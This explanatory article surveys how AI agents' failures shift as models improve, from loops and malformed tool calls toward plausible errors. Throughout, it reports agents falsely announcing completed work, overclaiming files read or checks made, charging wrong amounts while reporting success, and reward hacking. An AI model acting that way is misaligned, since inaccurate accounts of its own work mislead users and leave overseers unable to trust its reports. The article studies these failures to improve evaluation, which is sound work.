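# How the mistakes of AI agents change as models grow more capable

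## What counts as an agent's mistake, and what makes it easy to notice?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research, often with nobody watching each step. Early agents tended to fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that had already failed or running out of steps before producing anything useful. More capable agents fail less often on a given task, but a larger share of their remaining failures seem to look like finished work, and the agent often reports that the job is done. Whether this shift is real, and how large it is, depends a good deal on what counts as a failure and who can see it.

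### How a run works

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns that text into actions. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a function that looks up an order. When the model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), the scaffold executes it and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool or the scaffold stops the run at a step limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who test agents, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the scaffold and the model together.

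Each run leaves a transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. It also leaves an end state, which is the condition of the files, database or other system that the agent worked on. The final report is the message in which the agent tells the user what it did, and it may not match the end state. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

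A benchmark adds a grader, which decides whether the run succeeded. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used example in which agents serve the customers of a made-up shop and a made-up airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools, and may take at most 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and know how much money that would save. The grader is a short program that runs after the conversation ends. It compares the shop's database with the one database a correct run would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed, in this case the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The run scores 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

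Other benchmarks use human graders or an LLM judge, a language model that reads the run and decides whether it succeeded. Grading programs are cheap and consistent, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. LLM judges handle open-ended work better but are less consistent, so developers calibrate them against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

### End state, process and report

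Suppose a customer buys a $60 lamp and a $40 kettle with a $10 coupon, paying $90 in total. The lamp is faulty, so the customer returns it and asks the shop's agent for a refund. The shop's policy spreads a coupon over the items in proportion to their price, so the correct refund is $54.

We can judge this run by its end state (whether the database shows $54 going back to the right card), its process (whether the agent verified the customer's identity and got a yes before moving money) and its report (whether what the agent told the customer is true). A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own grader could give full marks to an agent that broke the policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation.

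*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looks for "corrupt successes", runs that reach the correct end state but break a rule or misinform the customer on the way. The researchers took τ-bench runs by three models and used an LLM judge to compare what each agent said with what its tools had returned and what it had actually done. In one corrupt success, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. In another, the agent rebooked a traveller correctly but said the 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. The benchmark passed both. The judge could be wrong too, but the researchers checked all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed more than nine in ten.

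Graders also fail runs that should pass. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, the same model first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed the faults and loosened the scaffold, the model scored 95%. A failing grade is therefore usually good evidence that the agent made a mistake, but it isn't proof.

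Anthropic's guide includes a sketch of a grader for a refund task. The grader checks that the refund's status is "processed", that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the amount was no more than $100. For the lamp order, those checks would pass a refund of $54, but they would also pass one of $60 or $90.

### Outcome against claim

Crossing the end state with the final report gives the basic vocabulary.

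| | The agent reports success | The agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **End state correct** | True success | No settled name |
| **End state wrong** | False success | Honest failure |

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied both kinds of failure in runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Among runs the benchmark had marked as failed, Advani searched the agent's closing message for phrases that signal completion ("has been processed") and phrases that signal failure or handover ("I cannot"). Messages with both or neither were labeled ambiguous. The rule is somewhat imprecise, since it counts a run that closes with "shall I proceed?" as an honest failure although the message admits nothing. Still, a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

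Some runs don't fit in the table because the agent makes no claim about whether it succeeded. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment and shopping apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. In 3,120 of the 8,190 AppWorld runs that Advani collected, the agent stopped without recording either. Advani treats these runs as incomplete and doesn't count them as false successes.

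Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. They asked coding agents to review folders of files, then checked which files the agents had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had appeared in a tool result. An agent that had skipped files could admit it, not mention it, or say it had read everything. Only the false statement is an overclaim, but Smyth and colleagues group it with the silent omissions as "misleading".

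False success, then, compares the report with the world, and overclaiming compares it with the transcript. The refund shows how they separate:

- The agent never calls the refund tool and tells the customer that $54 is on its way. This is a false success and also an overclaim.
- The agent refunds $60 and says so. The amount is wrong, so this is a false success, but the report matches what the agent did and there is no overclaim.
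- The agent refunds $54, correctly, and adds that it checked the order for earlier refunds. It made no such check. The task succeeded and the agent overclaimed.

"Premature completion claim" is the general name for declaring a task finished before it is. None of these terms implies a motive, but Ryan Greenblatt's term "apparent-success-seeking" names a proposed cause, a learned tendency to make work look successful at the expense of other aims.

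Hallucination and reward hacking are related but differ from these terms. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible but incorrect statement that a model makes instead of admitting uncertainty. A hallucination can be about anything, whereas a completion claim is about the agent's own work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting gaps in the measurement instead of achieving the intended outcome. An agent can do this whether or not it reports its work truthfully.

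### What it takes to notice

People can notice a conspicuous failure without checking the work, but a plausible error looks correct until someone checks the work against the task or the world. A practical way to classify a failure is by the easiest check that would reveal it. In rough order of increasing effort, the checks are glancing at the output, running or using it, comparing it with the request, inspecting the end state, and having an expert study it.

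| What the refund agent does | What the customer reads | Cheapest check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the same wrong order number until it hits the step limit | Nothing | A glance |
| Writes a malformed tool call that crashes the scaffold | Half a sentence, then an error | A glance |
| Gets a refusal from the refund tool and hands the case to a human | "I could not issue this refund" | A glance (an honest failure) |
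| Issues no refund and invents a tracking link | "Follow your refund here" | Using the output: the link is dead |
| Refunds the whole order | "Your $90 refund for the lamp is on its way" | Comparing it with the request |
| Never calls the refund tool | "Your refund of $54 has been processed" | Inspecting the end state |
| Refunds the lamp's list price | "Your refund of $60 has been processed" | Expert study: working through the coupon rule |

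The wrong amounts are realistic. Yao and colleagues read through 36 failed shop runs of GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and attributed 55% of the failures to wrong details. In these cases, the agent filled in part of a tool call incorrectly, or it omitted or misstated information the customer needed, such as a total price.

The table describes a scale, and where to draw a line on it is partly a matter of convenience. The dead link is a borderline case, because the message looks fine but one click reveals the error. The same error can also be easier or harder to notice depending on what the agent reports. If the agent that refunds $90 had written only "your refund has been processed", comparing the message with the request would not reveal the mistake, and someone would have to look in the database. How hard a mistake is to check also depends on who is checking. The shop can query its own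 database in seconds, while the customer has to wait for a bank statement.

This is why the words "loud" and "silent", which several authors use for roughly this contrast, need some care. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that serve language models, calls a failure loud if standard monitoring detects it, for instance as a server error or a crash, and silent if the server reports no problem. By that standard, an empty reply to the refund request can be silent if the server delivered it normally, even though the failure is obvious to the customer.

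Wu (2026) runs a personal-assistant agent, and *When Errors Become Narratives* documents 22 incidents in which something went wrong while every automated indicator stayed green. In one, an error page from a failed web request got into the material the model was meant to summarise. The model turned it into a fluent industry analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system delivered this to the user as a routine digest. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for this pattern, in which a conspicuous failure at one stage becomes a plausible error at the next. Roughly 70% of the silent failures came to light because a person read the output, while the system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. The evidence comes from a single system whose own operators classified the failures, and it cannot include failures that nobody noticed.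 Still, it shows that a reader who knows enough to doubt the output may notice errors that software misses.

Agents have a similar difficulty with their own tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models. Some faults returned an explicit error, while others returned a wrong value in the correct format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, partly because these tools produce real errors of their own. An agent that accepts a wrong price from the order system will refund the wrong amount, and its transcript will support its report of the refund.

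### How many failures, and what kind

Kraishan also writes of "measuring the shape of failures rather than counting them". The shape and number of failures can move in opposite directions, as in these invented figures for two refund agents.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| True successes | 60 | 88 |
| Conspicuous failures | 30 | 3 |
| Plausible errors | 10 | 9 |
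| Plausible errors as a share of failures | 25% | 75% |
| Plausible errors as a share of runs that look finished | 14% | 9% |

A much larger share of the newer agent's failures are hard to notice. That share rose from 25% to 75% almost entirely because there were fewer conspicuous failures. The newer agent still makes slightly fewer plausible errors in total, and a customer who receives a normal-looking confirmation has less reason to doubt it than before. If the newer agent had produced 20 plausible errors and 77 true successes, the hard-to-notice share would have risen similarly, to 87%, but the customer would be worse off, because 21% of the runs that looked finished would be wrong.

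Published figures are often only shares, and their denominators differ. Advani divides false successes by failed runs, and Smyth and colleagues divide overclaims by incomplete reviews. Neither figure gives the chance that a given "done" message is false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

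## How did early agents fail, and which of those failures remain?

Papers from 2022 to 2024 describe in some detail how early agents got stuck in loops, garbled their tool calls and ran out of steps. The same papers also describe many wrong results from these agents that looked finished, so early agents differed less from later ones than it first seems.

### The record from 2022 to 2024

Many agents still follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022), in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the result before writing the next thought. They had PaLM-540B, a large Google model, answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and then read 50 of the runs that gave a wrong answer. They put 47% of these failures down to reasoning errors, which included runs where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They call this repetition frequent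 but give no separate figure for it. When the same model answered without tools, 56% of its failures were hallucinations. Access to Wikipedia eliminated these plausible errors among the failures they read, but it introduced repetition, which is easier to notice.

Loops became notorious with AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023 that let GPT-4 split a goal into sub-tasks and pursue them on its own. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) notes that AutoGPT could get stuck in a loop and had no way to recognise this, but doesn't report how often it happened. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested agents of this type on 50 requests in a simulated online shop. It also gives no loop counts, but it reports that Vicuna, an open model, scored zero because it could not write its replies in the required format.

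| Result in 50 shopping runs | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right purchase | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong purchase | 37 | 22 |
| No purchase | 7 | 16 |

A missing purchase is easier to notice than a wrong one, which shows up only when someone compares the product with the request. The stronger model therefore had a larger number of obvious failures and fewer plausible errors, the reverse of the shift people describe in later agents. The test was small, but it suggests that the shift isn't automatic.

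*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments and recorded why each run ended. The table gives the share of runs that ended for each reason, both overall for commercial and open models and in three of the environments for all models combined.

| How the run ended | Commercial | Open | Operating system | Database | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 61.5% | 39.1% | 75.0% | 37.9% | 13.1% |
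| Context limit exceeded | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Invalid format | 6.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| Invalid action | 4.6% | 13.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 64.1% |
| Task limit exceeded | 24.9% | 36.9% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 22.1% |

An invalid action is one in the right format that the environment doesn't allow. "Task limit exceeded" covers runs in which the model used up its turns or repeated itself for many turns. The mix of failures varies greatly between environments, partly because the database task checked the format strictly and allowed no retries, while the household task required the model to pick from a long list of permitted actions.

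"Completed" only means that the run ended normally. In the operating-system task, the average success rate was 10.8%, so roughly 64% of all runs, or about 72% of the failures, ended normally with a wrong result. Some of these errors may have been obvious, but the tasks included questions such as how many users have a home directory outside the usual folder, where a wrong number is hard to spot.

Coding agents had a similar mixture of failures. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo tried to fix real bugs in Python projects and solved 12.5% of 2,294 tasks. In 51.7% of runs, it made at least one edit that failed a syntax check. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. An LLM judge sorted 248 unsuccessful runs by cause, agreeing with the researchers on 87% of a hand-labeled sample. It attributed 52.0%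 of the failures to a fix that was wrong or too narrow, already this agent's most common failure in 2024, and 23.4% to a series of failed edits.

The scaffold also hid some of the conspicuous failures. When a run exceeded its $4 budget, the scaffold automatically submitted whatever edits the agent had made. About 31% of runs ended this way, and someone who saw only the patch could not tell that the agent had never decided it was finished.

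### How a run breaks down

A typical loop develops as follows:

1. The agent issues a command, and the command fails.
2. The scaffold adds both the command and its error message to the context, the text that the model reads before its next step.
3. The model continues the pattern in that text and writes the same command again.
4. The command fails for the same reason, and the scaffold adds a second copy of the exchange.
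5. This continues until the run reaches its limit on steps, tokens (words or parts of words) or money.

Agents can also repeat a cycle of several actions. In one household task from AgentBench, GPT-3.5 had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2. The simulator replied that cabinet 1 was closed, presumably because the agent had not walked over to cabinet 2. GPT-3.5 wrote an apology for the confusion, opened cabinet 1 again and repeated the cycle several more times. GPT-4 walked to each place in turn and eventually found the soap, which was already on the countertop.

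Step 3 is odd, because an error message ought to make the failed command less likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether it does, using six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For an action *a* that fails in context *C*, Gumaan defines the "corrective gain" of recording the failure as

G = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, followed by *a* and its error message)

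A positive G means the record makes the model less likely to repeat the action, but G was negative for all six models. On average, the probability of the failed action, among four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. This separates the effect of having the text of the call in the context from the effect of learning that the call failed. Having the text in the context accounted for 83% of the increase. Language models tend to copy text they have just read, and in these models the error message had too little influence to counteract that.

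The result explains why some obvious fixes don't work. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability that it would. Deleting the failed attempt and trying again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most likely output will write the same action given the same context. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Larger models from the same family copied less, but Gumaan warns against extrapolating, because the projected size at which copying reaches zero ranges from 20 to 79 billion parameters depending on which model one leaves out.

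An agent can also start to loop because the record of an earlier call is missing. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and sampled its next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This seems to contradict Gumaan, but Gumaan tested much smaller models and studied failed calls. The record of a completed call, unlike that of a failed one, contains the answer the agent was looking for.

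Malformed tool calls occur when the text a model tends to write doesn't match the format the scaffold can read. In AgentBench's database task, the model had to write an action label followed by a database query. In one run, GPT-4 instead wrote a short tutorial on the relevant type of query, with a template, and ended with "Let's execute this operation." The scaffold had nothing to execute. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on a style it had learned in training. After a malformed call, a scaffold can end the run, as AgentBench did here, or return an error and ask for another attempt, as SWE-agent does.

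Context overflow occurs when an agent's history, which grows with each tool result, exceeds the number of tokens the model can read at once. If the scaffold does nothing, the run stops. In AgentBench, this happened only to two older models with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Most scaffolds now drop or summarise old messages so that the run can continue, but the agent may lose the record of what it has already done. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) gives the example of a web page so large that the agent loses parts of the earlier conversation. This loss can cause the agent to loop. Qwen3-8B repeated at least one call in 29.0% of runs when Chen and colleagues gave it the full history, in 57.3% when they summarised the history at 4,096 tokens, and in 64.7% when they summarised it at 2,048.

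### Better models and better scaffolds

Researchers can separate the effect of a better model from that of a better scaffold by changing one and keeping the other fixed. AgentBench ran all its models in the same scaffold, so the lower rates of invalid formats and actions among commercial models reflect the models themselves. Yang and colleagues kept GPT-4 Turbo and changed SWE-agent's scaffold, testing each version on the same 300 tasks. The full system solved 18.0% of them. Removing the syntax check that rejects broken edits lowered this to 15.0%, as did keeping the full history instead of shortening all but the last five tool results. Removing the dedicated editing command lowered it to 10.3%.

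Step limits are the crudest remedy because they end a loop without preventing it, but they often reduce performance very little. In ReAct, fewer than 1% of the correct answers on the Wikipedia questions took all seven permitted steps. Lu and colleagues found only marginal gains after about ten rounds.

Loop detection ends such runs sooner. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the evaluators stopped an agent that kept issuing near-identical commands, and Li (2024), in *Focused ReAct*, added early stopping to the ReAct pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an automatic version in which the scaffold stores a fingerprint of each tool call and its arguments, then reports a loop if the same fingerprint recurs within a set number of steps. That rule can stop an agent that sensibly reruns the same tests after each edit. OpenHands,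 a scaffold for coding agents, waits until the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. This avoids the false alarm but would miss most of GPT-3.5's search of the cabinets, where the actions alternated.

Blocking a repeated call doesn't remove the model's tendency to make it. Chen and colleagues tried a scaffold that refused exact duplicates and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. Training worked better. Their method pairs each repeated call with the first later action that broke the loop, and trains the model to prefer that action. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%.

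However, the success rate of Qwen3-8B barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Before the training, 85% of looping runs failed, so failures without a loop made up less than 30% of all runs. Afterwards, they made up at least 68%. The training had mostly replaced looping failures with failures that are harder to detect automatically, although a run without a loop can still fail in an obvious way. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the same training cut loops from 38.5% to 12.9% of runs and raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%, so some of its loops had probably prevented a correct answer.

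Constrained output formats prevent malformed calls by stopping the model from writing anything the scaffold can't parse. They guarantee the form of a call but not its content, so a refund tool will accept $60 as readily as $54. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a test in which models had to make several function calls. Dedicated function-calling modes averaged about 77.5 errors in the number of calls, compared with about 21 for ordinary prompting. The review concludes that structured modes change the kinds of errors models make rather than simply eliminating them.

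### What remains in 2025 and 2026

The old failures are still easy to find in open and mid-range models. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 transcripts from Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. Their overall accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 58.5% to 92.2%. Each model attempted ten office tasks, such as creating folders or querying a database, 30 times each, with at most 20 rounds per attempt and one tool call per round.

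Roig found four recurring patterns of failure. One is "fragile execution under load", where load means the demands of a long or complicated task. It consists of malformed tool calls, erratic recovery from errors, and generation loops, in which the model repeats itself within a single reply, sometimes until it reaches the limit on output length. One task required a tree of folders and files, and an agent that created them one at a time could run out of rounds after a few failed calls.

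The other three patterns tend to produce plausible errors. The agents guessed how a database was organised instead of checking, substituted a similar item for one that didn't exist, or used irrelevant data that Roig's benchmark included as a distraction. Size alone did not prevent these errors. Llama 4 Maverick has about twelve times as many parameters as Granite 4 Small but did only slightly better on some tasks. Roig credits DeepSeek V3.1's reliability mainly to reinforcement learning late in its training, because an earlier version with the same architecture scored lower.

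Several studies found repeated calls in widely used models:

- Lu and colleagues examined 104 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Some repeated a failed sub-task indefinitely. In one run, a stray space in a column name caused an error, the agent's alternative approach returned an empty table, and it kept failing until it ran out of attempts.
- *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collected cases in which GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and other models kept issuing the same invalid action on websites. The benchmark presents a model with the situation after the third repetition and tests whether it changes course.
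- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that an unnamed "Model F" made an identical call at least three turns running in 12.4% of its runs. In one case it was still announcing that it would give up at turn 71, an honest failure that the agent could not manage to end.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate technical faults, also reports that agents repeated calls and that a substantial fraction of errors were purely syntactic, such as malformed arguments. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of long conversations in which coding agents increasingly reread files and repeated calls that had already failed.

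Gemini 3.1 Pro is the strongest model with detailed figures on loops. Chen and colleagues tested it alongside other Gemini, Qwen and Llama models. With its full history, it looped less than the two other Gemini models they compared, but compressing the history made its loops 2.9 times as common, the largest increase of the three. With compression, it failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. Harder tasks probably cause both loops and failures, so the loops may not explain the whole difference.

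These loops are often milder than AutoGPT's. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if it contains even one repeated call with the same result, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed about half of such runs correctly. Their main setup for Qwen3-8B is also harsh, because it compresses the history at 4,096 tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo could already read 128,000 in 2024. An agent can still make the old mistake, such as rereading the same file, and then deliver a tidy answer, so the user would have to open the transcript to notice.

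## What changes when newer or stronger models attempt the same tasks?

The most direct test is to give an older and a newer model the same tasks and sort each model's failed runs by cause. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) includes a small comparison of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, while working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released about a year later, and gave each run one label.

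| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Abandoning the task prematurely | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
| Other | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

If both models were equally prone to repeating actions, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.002 by Fisher's exact test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For abandonment, the probability is about 0.07, which is suggestive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both probabilities are somewhat too low because METR ran each model about eight times per task, and two failures on the same task aren't fully independent.

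The rise in abandonment is also hard to interpret because the label covers both agents that gave up midway and submitted a nonsensical answer, which is an obvious failure, and agents that submitted a solution without checking it, whose errors may look plausible. The table is fairly clear evidence that one kind of obvious failure declined, but much weaker evidence of what replaced it.

Kwa and colleagues warn that o1's failures fell on harder tasks, because o1 had solved more of the easy ones, and that abandoning tasks may be a quirk of o1. The two models also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, which its scaffold executed. Because o1 seemed to struggle as an agent, METR gave it a scaffold in which the model proposed six commands at each step and scored each one twice, and the scaffold executed the command with the best average. To add variety, the model ignored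 the current plan in three of the six proposals. This scaffold may prevent some loops whichever model it runs.

Notes on individual runs include plausible errors that older models made and newer ones avoided. When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o looked for the tallest building completed in 1972. A preview version of o1 read the question correctly.

### Successive generations

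Newer comparisons cover models up to autumn 2026. OpenAI's *LifeVal* (2026) tests five successive models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on 169 consumer tasks. Only GPT-5.2, the oldest, ever ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. The most stable failure across all five was incorrect information or a bad recommendation, often because the model had missed something in the user's personal conversations. This pattern is consistent with conspicuous failures disappearing first.

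GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, also reported more often that it could not find or verify information, and more often left a required action undone. It openly admitted the first kind of failure, so its failures did not simply become harder to notice.

*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of incident response, assigns each failure to one class and allows us to compare counts as well as shares. "Never declared" apparently means that the agent never announced that the incident was over, "too early" that it announced this prematurely, and "not lasting" that its fix did not hold. Multiplying each model's total failures by its published shares gives these approximate counts for two pairs of successive models.

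| Model | Failures | Never declared | Too early | Not lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 220 | 35 (16%) | 56 (25%) | 49 (22%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 21 (13%) | 51 (32%) | 38 (24%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 178 | 10 (6%) | 53 (30%) | 53 (30%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 171 | 46 (27%) | 43 (25%) | 44 (26%) |

From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, premature declarations of success rose from a quarter to a third of failures, though their number fell slightly. Between the two OpenAI models, the share fell. GPT-6 Sol failed almost as often as its predecessor, but it made no declaration of success in more than a quarter of its failures. Operators would probably prefer that, because an incident is more likely to keep getting attention if nobody has declared it over.

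In some model families, newer models run out of steps less often, though it still happens. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that share a computer with other agents, with a limit of 20 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash got stuck repeating searches and reached the limit on 89% of tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached it on 41%, partly because it kept checking what the other agents were doing.

In *Reveree* (2026), which tests agents on reverse engineering, the newer model's failures were still easy to notice. Most GPT-5 runs exhausted the budget (69%) or hit a cap on planning rounds (26%), while most GPT-5.4 runs exhausted the budget (73%) or ended when the agent gave up (24%). This is probably partly because the agent has to extract a secret string from a program, and it is hard to produce a nearly right string that would fool anyone.

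The clearest counterexample is in software. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 as an LLM judge to sort the failed runs of six models that all used the same scaffold. The table below regroups the counts as shares of each model's failures. A missing submission is easy to notice, and a syntax error shows up as soon as someone runs the code, so plausible errors are most likely to be among the remaining submissions.

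| Model | Tasks solved | Nothing submitted | Submitted with a syntax error | Submitted with another fault | Stuck in a loop (part of "nothing submitted") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 73% | 8% | 19% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 26% | 23% | 51% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 56% | 3% | 41% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 47% | 30% | 23% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 28% | 26% | 46% | 0% |
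| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 53% | 23% | 24% | 10% |

GPT-4o is more than a year older than GPT-5 and solved far fewer tasks, but it never got stuck in a loop. It submitted something in 72% of its failures, compared with 27% for GPT-5, so the share of failures that look finished doesn't simply rise with capability. Among the other models, Opus 4.1 fits the expected rise, but Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't.

Part of the explanation may be that the budget cut off many runs that would otherwise have ended in a submission. Deng and colleagues limited these runs to 50 turns and $2 each, and GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks, against 41.8% in their main results. The judge attributed nearly all of GPT-5's missing submissions to poor use of tools, but it was given only the last 20 turns of each run. The counts are also inconsistent, with 789 failures listed for GPT-4o on a set of 731 tasks, so small differences between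 the rows mean little.

### When an old diagnosis stops working

The cause of a failure can change between model generations even if the task and scaffold do not. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang et al., 2026) studied agents that attack small simulated networks. In the main task, the agent must find a generated value, complete eight intermediate actions and then use the value to reach the final result. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed. In most of its failed runs, it never found the value, although the failures looked like a problem with remembering it. The agent kept trying to log in to one service without credentials instead of exploring the web services.

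To test this diagnosis, Shao and colleagues sent the agent a message early in each run. The message either explained which services used which protocol or was a placebo of the same length with no useful information. They fixed the whole design in advance and later repeated the experiment unchanged with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, with the hint | 83 of 87 (95%) | 72 of 91 (79%) |
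| Found the value, with the placebo | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
| Completed the task, with the placebo | 56 of 87 (64%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |
| Completed the task after finding the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (98%) | 90 of 249 (36%) |

The hint helped the older model a lot and hurt the newer one. The newer model almost always found the value without help but then failed later, and overall it completed the task less often than the older model. Shao and colleagues do not identify the cause of the later failures, but limits carried over from the first study, such as 1,024 tokens per reply, may have suited the older model better.

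The experiment shows that a team can't assume a fix for an older model's failures will work on a newer model. A developer who had added the hint for the old model and kept it after upgrading would have made the new model perform worse. The experiment didn't measure how noticeable the failures were, so it is not direct evidence that they shifted from conspicuous to plausible.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in 705 problems reported on GitHub by people who ran or fine-tuned open models themselves. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, crashes fell from 81.3% to 61.8% of reports, while incorrect output rose from 14.0% to 29.4%. From Qwen to Qwen2.5, incorrect output rose from 20.8% to 40.1%.

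The Llama and Qwen figures look similar as shares of all reports but differ as counts. Total reports fell by 68% between the two Llama versions, and reports of incorrect output fell from about 15 to about 10, judging by the published percentages. For Qwen, total reports barely changed, but reports of incorrect output roughly doubled, from about 51 to 99. The number of reports also depends on how many people use a model and for how long. Most of the crashes came from software dependencies and configuration, and "incorrect output" includes gibberish and endless repetition, so these reports are at best analogous to agents' mistakes.

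### Stronger and weaker models of similar date

Other studies compare models that were available at about the same time. These studies can show how failures vary with capability, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer releases a successor, because the models usually come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

*WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague. All the models had the same prompts, tools and 30-step limit. The stronger models' most common failure was wrong output, while the smallest models most often ran out of steps.

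Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how often agents declared a task finished when they had failed it. If an agent declared the task finished in 88% of a model's runs and 59% of runs passed, at least 29% of runs were declared finished but failed. The last two columns give this minimum for five of the nine models.

| Model | Passed | Hit the step limit | Agent declared the task finished | Declared finished but failed (at least) | As a share of failures (at least) |
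|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 17% | 82% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 10% | 88% | 29% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 17% | 79% | 27% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 34% | 58% | 17% | 29% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 22% | 58% | 35% | 14% | 17% |

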